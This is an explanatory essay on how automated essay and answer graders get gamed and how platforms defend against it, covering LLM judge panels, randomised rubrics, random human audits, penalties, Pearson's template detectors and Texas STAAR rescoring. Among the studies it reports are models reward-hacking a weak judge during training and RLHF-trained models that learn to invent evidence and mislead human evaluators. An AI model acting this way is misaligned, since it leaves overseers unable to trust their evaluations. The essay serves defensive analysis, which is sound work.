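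None of these studies used texts written to fool the panel, and correlations measured on honest texts can mislead. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by only some of the judges by reversing the correct label on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs. They chose pairs where the judges most swayed by the order of the answers already backed the answer that would become wrong. As they reversed more labels, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent, while the accuracy of verdicts backed by at least three quarters of them dropped to 79%. A contributor who finds a trick that works on most of a panel creates a similar situation.

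The direct evidence on whether panels reduce gaming is inconsistent. In the medical exam described earlier, five models voting together accepted more mixed answers than one model alone when the trick was new to them. Developers had already tried combining reward models, and according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (cited in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

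### An audit of twelve essay graders

Graders on a panel can also differ in how strict they are. In August 2026 Sunkavalli published an audit of twelve language models from four companies. Each marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam at least three times. Eleven also marked 1,400 American school essays. The twelfth did not because its provider restricted access to it partway through the study.

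The Brazilian essays had human marks from essay-correction websites. On a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 marked them an average of 30 points higher than the humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they did not show this gap. On the American essays, two trained human markers differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the strictest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% apart.

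Eleven of the twelve models were too strict on the Brazilian essays. The twelve offsets average −88 points, so the full panel's mean score would be 88 points too low. The human marks are imperfect, but an error in them would shift every model's offset equally and leave the 219-point spread unchanged.

Asking the same model to mark again made its marks more stable but not more accurate. For nine of the twelve models, a single marking already met the study's standard for consistency. Yet on three of the four sets of American essays, even the best model's scores differed more from a trained marker's than a second trained marker's did.

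Sunkavalli divides the variance in scores into three parts. Differences in strictness between graders had a standard deviation of about 64 points, disagreements about particular essays about 59, and differences between repeated markings by the same model about 43. Averaging three markings by the same model reduces the last figure to about 25 but doesn't change the other two.

When a model marks five criteria in one call, a good overall impression can raise all five marks, which is known as a halo effect. Sunkavalli measured this by the correlation between errors on different criteria. In a test with six cheap models and 125 essays, using a separate call for each criterion cut the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls might also stop polish from raising the mark for argument, but Sunkavalli's audit included no gamed essays.

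Updating a model can change the marks it gives to the same essays. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered marks by 133 points on average, while the update from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three updates shifted marks by 19 to 71 points. If one model in a panel of five lowered its marks by 133 points, the panel's mean would fall by about 27. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each update would usually have caught four of the five shifts. Catching the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

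A platform can correct for strictness with anchor essays, which people have already marked. It measures the average difference between each model's marks and the human ones, then subtracts it from the model's marks. On other essays, this reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Sunkavalli recommends using 30 to 100. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

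The correction still makes a large difference to which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite human marks high enough to pass. After calibration on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Anchors correct a model's average strictness on essays like the anchors. Calibrating on honest essays therefore won't remove the extra credit a model gives for a trick.

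### Four kinds of randomness

A randomised rubric changes the target instead of adding graders. A platform can randomise four things, which offer different amounts of protection:

- **Wording.** The grader applies the same criteria in different words. This can defeat a trick that depends on the exact prompt, but a text that exploits the criteria keeps its advantage. Even a constant reply tuned on reworded prompts did almost as well on the official one, as described earlier.
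- **Criteria.** Each submission faces a few criteria from a larger pool, so a text tuned to some of them will often miss.
- **Weights.** All the criteria count, but their shares of the score vary. This hurts a text that is very strong on one criterion and ordinary on the rest.
- **Grader.** One model from a group marks each text. On average, a trick gains the same as it would from the mean of the whole group, and the platform pays for only one marking.

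Suppose a platform has twelve criteria, each scored from 0 to 10, and the final score is the mean score on the four criteria it uses. An ordinary text earns 5 on every criterion. One contributor knows that the platform has been using criteria 1 to 4 and finds ways to gain 4 undeserved points on each. Another adds fluent, confident prose that raises the score on every criterion by 2 points.

| Text | Always criteria 1 to 4 | Four of the twelve at random |
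|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 |
| Tuned to criteria 1 to 4 | 9 | 6.3 on average |
| Polish that every criterion rewards | 7 | 7 |

Under the random rubric, the tuned text loses two thirds of its advantage and the polished text loses none. Random weights wouldn't help against polish either. If polish raises the score on every criterion by 2 points and the weights add up to 1, the overall score rises by 2 whatever the weights are.

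The tuned text's average of 6.3 is also exactly what it would score if the platform used all twelve criteria every time. In general, the expected gain from a trick is:

expected gain = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here gₖ is the undeserved gain on criterion k, and wₖ is that criterion's average weight over all the draws. Contributors who want the highest average score should therefore write for the average rubric, just as they would if that rubric were fixed. The protection comes from the longer list of criteria, so a platform that can apply the whole list gets the same protection on average, without the chance variation in scores.

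Randomness makes tricks harder to discover. In an earlier example, a contributor needed 128 drafts of each kind to detect a 1-point trick when scores had a standard deviation of 4. If random criteria raised the standard deviation to 5, they would need 200. But randomness can also help the contributor. With a pass mark of 7, the tuned text has a 41% chance of passing each time, and a 79% chance of passing at least once in three attempts if each attempt draws new criteria.

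### A test of random criteria

Few studies have tested randomised rubrics. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents, randomly picks the wording of its judge's prompt for each call so that a model can't adapt to a single prompt, but using this defence doesn't show how well it works. Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* comes closest to a direct test, but it studied a model in training rather than people submitting texts.

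Yang and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini scored the answers against rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria, and at each training step a random 30% or 50% of the criteria were ignored. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly used complete rubrics to score the models' answers to other questions.

When the largest model trained on the full medical rubrics, Claude's score for it peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. Ignoring half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This only slowed the decline, and in science Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubrics. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because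 too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer.

Near-duplicate criteria weakened the defence. If two criteria both reward headings and the platform drops each independently with 50% probability, at least one survives 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it drops them together. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped them as a unit, Claude's scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. A pool of forty criteria may offer little more protection than a pool of ten if most of the forty reward the same features.

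They also tried a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differ most. It did worse than leaving the rubric alone, at 27.0% compared with 28.2%. The weights in this test were not random, and I know of no evidence that settles how well random weights work. Nearly all the results come from a single training run per setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

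The results may not carry over to people. Yang and colleagues show that random dropping changes only the scale of the average training signal. They suggest that it helps by adding noise, which slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. Noise can interfere with each of the thousands of small adjustments a model makes in training. It would not slow a contributor who already knows that graders like headings, because that person doesn't need to learn the trick.

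### Secrecy, luck and fairness

Choosing criteria at random also treats honest contributors unequally. A text with a strong argument but poor style might earn 9 on six of the twelve criteria and 3 on the other six. It deserves a 6, but with four random criteria it can score anything from 3 to 9, and it has a 27% chance of scoring 4.5 or less. An equally good text that earns 6 on every criterion always scores 6. Random selection therefore adds risk for contributors with uneven strengths, and it doesn't lower the score of a polished text that every criterion overrates.

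A random choice of grader can be even less fair. In Sunkavalli's audit, the same essay would score 219 points lower on average with Sonnet 4.6 than with Llama 3.3. Anchor essays can remove most of the average difference, but not the models' disagreements about individual essays. Randomly rewording the rubric may cause similar problems. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, about 95% of pairs of models kept the same order of strictness on the Portuguese rubric, but only 78% did on the English one.

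Some of this luck is avoidable. Yang and colleagues scored all the answers to a question on the same random criteria so that they could compare them fairly. An exam board could draw one set of criteria after the deadline and apply it to everybody. This works less well on a platform that accepts submissions all year, because later submitters could start to infer the criteria from the first scores. A platform could also keep correctness and evidence in every rubric and randomise only the less important criteria, so that no submission passes because the draw left out correctness or evidence.

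A platform that picks criteria at random can still publish the full pool. If it lists all twelve criteria and hides only which four it will use, honest contributors know what good work involves, and preparing for the whole list is close to what the platform wants. Keeping the pool secret would make it harder at first to tune submissions to the criteria but, like hiding scores, would favour coaching companies over newcomers.

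## Human checks, penalties and submission limits

Choosing grading criteria at random does not help when polish raises the score on every criterion, but a careful reader can still catch a submission that relies on polish. Exam boards and platforms use automated graders because having people read every submission would cost too much. They therefore have to decide which texts people will read and what happens to contributors caught gaming the grader.

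People can read texts that the software has flagged, audit a random sample of what the grader accepted, or score texts so that developers can recalibrate the grader. Texas does all three on STAAR, its school tests. The Texas Education Agency reports that people scored 28.2% of the 9.69 million reading and language arts answers in spring 2024, and the grader alone scored 71.8%. (The document also gives 72.2% for the grader, but the shares would then total more than 100%.) People scored about 9.6% of all answers because they were randomly selected, 2.3% because the answers had unusual features, and 16.4% because the grader had low confidence in its score. The human scorers didn't see the grader's score, and their score replaced it. Cambium then retrained the grader on part of the random sample.

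### Why flags miss new tricks

Flags work well for faults that developers already know about. When the Texas engine flagged answers full of words that weren't in its training data, expert scorers gave at least 97% of them a zero. The low-confidence flag is more general. It uses a statistical model to predict, from the engine's outputs, whether the engine's score will match a human's. The flag does find answers that are difficult to score. For the quality of ideas in an essay, the engine matched the human score exactly on 49% to 59% of the random sample, depending on the question, but on only 33% to 50% of the low-confidence essays.

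But if a trick makes a weak essay look like a typical strong one, the engine may give it a high score with high confidence, and no human reads it. Similarly, a template detector misses templates that aren't on its list.

Checking only flagged texts shows how often the flags are right, but not how many gamed texts the detector missed. Readers could confirm 95 of 100 flags even if the detector had missed thousands of gamed texts. A random audit can find these missed texts because a text that uses an unknown trick is as likely to be read as any other.

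### How many texts to audit

Suppose 2% of the texts a grader accepts are gamed, and an auditor always recognises a gamed text. The chance that 150 randomly chosen accepted texts are all honest is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so auditing them has about a 95% chance of catching at least one gamed text. This holds for a platform of any size, as long as it has accepted far more than 150 texts.

For other rates, the number of texts that need auditing is roughly 3 divided by the share that are gamed. That gives 600 texts if 0.5% are gamed and 3,000 if 0.1% are. By the same rule, an audit of 150 texts that finds no gaming suggests that the true share is below about 2%. If the audit finds three gamed texts, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

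If the platform had accepted 10,000 texts, 200 would be gamed, and an audit of 150 texts would find about three of them. Removing three barely reduces the total, but staff can study how they fooled the grader and search the other 9,850 texts for the same trick. Random audits are therefore a good way to discover tricks, which staff can then use flags to remove.

A platform may want to audit its most expensive texts more often. It can still estimate the overall share of texts that game the grader by weighting the results. If it reads 10% of the expensive texts and 1% of the rest, each cheaper text it reads should count ten times as much as each expensive one.

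### Correcting scores from a human sample

The audited texts now have two scores each, and the difference between them can correct the grader's average:

corrected average = grader's average for all texts + average of (human score − grader's score) in the sample

Suppose the grader's average over 10,000 texts is 70, and people score a random 200 of them, giving on average 5 points less than the grader gave the same texts. The corrected average is 65. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10 ÷ √200, or about 0.7 points, so the corrected average is probably within 1.4 points of the average people would have given all 10,000. This method works for a benchmark that compares averages, or for a platform that wants to know how much it overpays in total.

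Subtracting the average difference of 5 points from every score doesn't correct the scores of individual texts. The difference might arise because a fifth of the texts are gamed and score 25 points too high, while the rest are scored correctly. The subtraction would then leave the gamed texts 20 points too high and make the others 5 points too low. Calibration on anchor essays has the same limit.

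By Texas's own figures, the engine's average score on the six-point scale for ideas was within 0.12 points of the human average on all eight essay questions. But its score differed from the human score by two or more points on 7% to 13% of individual essays. Some of those differences come from the human scorers, who also disagree with each other.

Retraining can do more than shift the average, because the grader may learn which texts it overscores. Cambium's retraining samples had between 2,515 and 8,144 essays per question. If 2% of the writers had used the same trick, a sample would contain about 50 to 160 examples, which may or may not be enough. The medical grader ACTA learned to reject mixed answers after training on about 400 of them, but its trainers had labelled every one as wrong. In a random sample, the examples help only if the human scorers marked them down.

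### When gaming stops paying

Audits can also discourage gaming before it happens. Suppose an accepted text earns 100, honest work costs the contributor 40, and gaming costs 5. The grader accepts both kinds of text unless an audit catches the gaming, which happens with probability q. A contributor who is caught loses the reward and pays a penalty F. The average payoffs are:

honest work: 100 − 40 = 60

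gaming: (1 − q) × 100 − q × F − 5 = 95 − q × (100 + F)

Gaming earns less than honest work when q is greater than 35 ÷ (100 + F). Some contributors can't do the honest work and would otherwise earn nothing, so they stop gaming only when q is greater than 95 ÷ (100 + F).

| Penalty beyond losing the reward | Chance of being caught that deters someone who can do the work | Chance of being caught that deters someone who can't |
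|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 95% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 47.5% |
| 250 | 10% | 27% |
| 600 | 5% | 14% |

The model assumes that contributors know the chance of being caught, care only about their average payoff and can't avoid the penalty, and that honest contributors always get paid. In practice, grading and auditing errors can lower the honest payoff, which makes gaming more attractive. If the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of honest work, the honest payoff falls to 40, and with a penalty of 250 the chance of being caught needed to deter gaming rises from 10% to about 16%. If auditors instead falsely accuse 3% of honest contributors, who then lose the reward and pay the same penalty, the honest payoff falls to 49.5 and the chance needed rises to 13%.

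The chance of being caught is the share of texts audited multiplied by the chance that an auditor recognises the trick. An audit of 150 texts in 10,000 directly catches at most 1.5% of people gaming the grader, so the penalty would have to exceed 2,200 to deter those who could do the work. An audit can therefore be large enough to discover a trick but much too small to deter people from using it. Once a trick is discovered, searching older submissions for it would considerably raise the chance of being caught.

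Few platforms can fine a contributor 2,200. A ban is more practical, and it costs the contributor whatever they would have earned later. Someone who expects to submit five more honest texts at a profit of 60 each would lose 300, but they would lose very little if they could open a new account.

In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just short of the pass mark choose manipulation, which takes less effort but might fail, over improvement that would work. This suggests auditing extra texts just above the pass mark in addition to the random sample, because these people are likely to score there if their manipulation succeeds.

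### Making honest work the easier way to score

A scoring rule can sometimes make honest work the better choice even if cheating is never caught. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) imagine a student with limited time whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, while cheating on the test or copying homework answers from the internet raises only the mark for that part.

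Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that mark alone. If the two marks count equally, studying raises the overall grade by 2 points an hour, and cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. The student does best by studying, even though cheating or copying raises either mark faster. But if the test counted for 90% of the grade, cheating on it would add 2.7 points an hour and studying would still add 2, so the student would do better by cheating.

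Kleinberg and Raghavan prove exactly when such a balance exists. The student can replace an hour of studying with 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying and get the same marks, but this takes 80 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no rule that rewards higher marks could persuade the student to study. They also prove that if any such rule can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

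This is a reason for platforms to score things that honest work improves together but that someone gaming the grader has to fake separately, such as the text of a survey report and its raw data. It also explains why chatbots are such a problem for graders that only read prose. One low-effort prompt can raise the score on every criterion at once, so no choice of weights makes honest work more attractive. A human check of the data adds a score that polishing the prose alone doesn't raise.

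The proof assumes that the rule's designer knows how much each kind of effort raises each mark. This is hard to know in practice, and it changes whenever someone finds a new trick.

Repeated assessment may also help, because real skill lasts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models this by reducing the effective effort of improvement from c to (1 − βγ) × c, where β is how much people care about the future and γ is how much of an improvement they keep, both below 1. If one unit of improvement takes 40 units of effort and both numbers are 0.95, the effective effort is 3.9, compared with 5 for gaming. If both are 0.9, it is 7.6, and no design of the assessments can make improvement worthwhile. The benefit is plausible for language learners who will take several tests, but small for somebody selling a single report.

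### Pearson's campaign against templates

Pearson has combined detection, penalties and human review on PTE Academic, the main version of its English test. When the test began in 2009, the software already gave zero to answers that were off topic, unintelligible or too short. Memorised templates later became good enough to get past these checks. According to Hughes and Clesham, Pearson did more than five years of research before introducing new detectors in 2022. These cover the essay and two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture.

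Pearson first built a repository of known templates. For essays, software compared many candidates' answers and extracted recurring passages. Researchers then removed ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion", which a good essay may contain. They could trace every remaining template to a test-preparation website or forum. For the speaking tasks, people compiled the list by hand.

The detector gives each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1, based on matches with known templates, how densely the template text is packed, and whether the answer is coherent. Pearson trained it on human judgments, so a higher score means a human rater is more likely to call the answer gamed. From 2022, any answer with a gaming score above a set threshold automatically received a zero.

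To check the essay detector, Pearson had two raters independently judge 2,000 randomly selected essays. They agreed on 1,530. Of those, the detector flagged 16 (about 1%) that both raters had considered acceptable. Pearson then re-examined the 16 essays, found a lot of template text in all of them, and concluded that the detector had been right every time. For the speaking tasks, the raters agreed on 823 of 1,000 answers, and the detector flagged none that both had accepted.

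That conclusion is too generous, because Pearson rechecked only the essays on which the detector and the raters disagreed. It also knew which essays the detector had flagged, which made it easy to side with the software. The test left out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed with each other, where a wrong zero is most likely. Hughes and Clesham don't report how many gamed essays the detector missed. In a smaller test by Samant and colleagues, a Pearson detector missed more than 40% of them. Still, the figures suggest that the detector rarely gave a zero to an essay that raters clearly considered honest, which matters most when no person reviews the decision.

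In 2024 Pearson added human raters to score the content of the two speaking tasks. With each answer, they see a label that describes the evidence of gaming as significant, some, or little to none. If a rater and the software give different content scores, a senior rater decides. The labels help because no rater can remember every template in circulation, but a rater who has seen the label is no longer an independent check on the detector. Texas instead hid the engine's score from its raters. A company could give raters the label and still get an independent first opinion by showing the label only after they have recorded that opinion.

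Hughes and Clesham report a correlation of 0.95 between speaking scores with and without human raters among 998 people in a field test. They expect honest candidates' scores to stay the same and candidates who use templates moderately to lose points. The correlation fits that prediction but doesn't test it, because a few large deductions would hardly change the correlation. The raters in the field test also didn't see the labels.

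Pearson extended human marking on 7 August 2025. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that a person and software now both mark content on seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay, and that if their marks differ, a second person decides. The raters see only the answer, and software alone still judges pronunciation and fluency. Pearson also added two speaking tasks, in which candidates respond to a situation or summarise a group discussion. In its press release, Pearson (2025) calls the new scoring a better way to detect copied or unoriginal answers, but gives no figures for how well it works.

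### Rescoring in Texas

In Texas, the argument has mostly been about scores that are too low. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, equal to about 21% of the number of requests. School districts requested the reviews partly because they distrusted the automated scoring engine.

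These results don't prove that the engine is worse than people. Of the answers whose scores were raised, software had originally scored 58% and people 42%. People score only a little over a quarter of all answers, so human-scored answers were overrepresented among those raised. That may be because people receive the harder answers, or because of which tests the districts chose to send.

Some scores would rise on review even if the original scores were fair. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) notes that a review can raise a score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Suppose two competent scorers agree 60% of the time, and when they disagree, the second is equally likely to score higher or lower. Reviews would then raise 20% of scores. Districts also pick tests that look underscored, which would increase that percentage.

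The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain this way. About 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas districts submitted for rescoring received higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Even careful selection by the districts seems unlikely to produce so many large increases, so something probably went wrong with the original scoring. It is unclear from the figures whether software or people were responsible.

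The agency points out that the corrections are a tiny share of all scores, and Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) puts them at less than 0.5% of written reading answers. Most answers were never rechecked, so this is not an error rate. The random sample from 2024 is much better evidence. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score exactly 87.1% of the time on average, while two human scorers gave exactly the same score 84.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had settled some of the final scores.

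A lawsuit over the engine failed in July 2025. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, decided by the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals, 33 districts argued that unexplained results cast doubt on automated scoring. The state's experts defended the engine, and the districts offered no expert testimony in reply. The court also observed that rescoring shows whether a person and the software agreed, but not necessarily which was right. The ruling depended heavily on what evidence the districts had brought, so it doesn't settle how accurate the engine is.

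Rescoring can still matter a great deal to a student. At one Dallas high school in 2025, it turned seven failed English tests into passes. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington's rescoring results came too late to count in that year's school ratings. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* says 38 of the district's campuses received higher scores in December.

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically sent essays to human readers for rescoring when a student is one point from the next performance level. A new law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency started early. This is a sensible use of human readers, because one point can change whether these students pass.

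None of this catches gaming, however. Nobody appeals a score that is too high, and a reviewer who notices that an essay is padded or memorised can't lower its score. In the Texas system, only the random sample could reveal a trick that raises the engine's scores, and only if somebody studies the essays the engine overscored.

According to the agency, having people score everything would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. The court put the total at about 15.8 million written answers in 2024, of which software graded roughly three quarters. The added cost would therefore be about $1.30 to $1.70 for each answer that people scored instead of software. At that price, a few thousand extra audits would cost very little, but looking for unfamiliar tricks would require slower and more expensive reading.

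### Human checkers make mistakes too

An audit depends on its readers noticing mistakes, and training an AI model to win human approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. The model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers then trained it with a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments.

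Researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which answer was right. Before the model was trained with a reward model, these evaluators accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers. Afterwards they accepted 65.1%, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, although the model had hardly become more accurate. When the reward model was instead trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the rate rose by about as much, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

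The trained model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. In a separate test with computer programs, evaluators could run the code, but the share of faulty programs they accepted still rose by 18.3 percentage points. Some of those programs passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write but failed on harder cases.

The evaluators had three minutes for each question, though each came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. A professional auditor with more time should do better, but platforms that pay auditors per text create similar time pressure. Contributors who revise their work until it persuades people are also following the same process as the training, only more slowly.

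The more gamed texts auditors miss, the more audits a platform needs. If 2% of texts are gamed and auditors miss 41.0% of them, 150 audits have an 83% chance of finding at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 250. If auditors miss 65.1%, the chance with 150 audits falls to 65%, and reaching 95% takes about 430. A platform can measure its auditors' miss rate by mixing texts it knows are gamed into the ones they check. It can then decide whether to pay for more audits or for slower ones in which auditors open the sources and check the data.

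### Caps, fees and deposits

A limit on submissions is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge quality. If a preprint server limits each person to two papers a month, the moderators may have less to read.

But such a cap doesn't stop people from submitting one or two thin papers each. Co-authors can also get around it by taking turns as the submitter, and a productive researcher with three good papers has to wait.

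Caps are more useful against people who submit many versions and keep the best score. In the earlier example of ten equally good drafts, a cap of two submissions would cut the expected gain from 6.2 points to 2.3. A cap works only if the platform can stop people from opening more accounts.

A fee for every submission discourages people who expect most of their texts to fail. Suppose a text costs 5 to produce, has a 10% chance of acceptance and earns 100 if accepted. Its average profit is 5, so a fee of 6 would stop people from submitting it. An honest contributor whose profit was 60 would still make 54. But the fee doesn't make honest work more attractive than reliable gaming, because it lowers both profits equally. It also hurts honest people whom the grader often rejects by mistake.

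A deposit that the platform keeps only if it catches gaming works like the penalty in the deterrence model. Because contributors pay in advance, they can't avoid the penalty by opening a new account. But the deposit may have to be large. In the example, a platform that catches 10% of gamers would need to hold 250 for a text that earns 100, which many honest people couldn't afford. The platform would also need a fair appeal process, since every false accusation would cost an honest contributor 350.

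Texas has a similar charge for rescoring, which is more likely to deter parents than large districts. A request costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests in 2026 and 34% came back higher, so it would have paid about $97 in fees for each raised score. A large district can afford that when its school ratings are at stake. The principal of one Dallas high school, where most students come from low-income families, thought parents there were unlikely to risk the $50.
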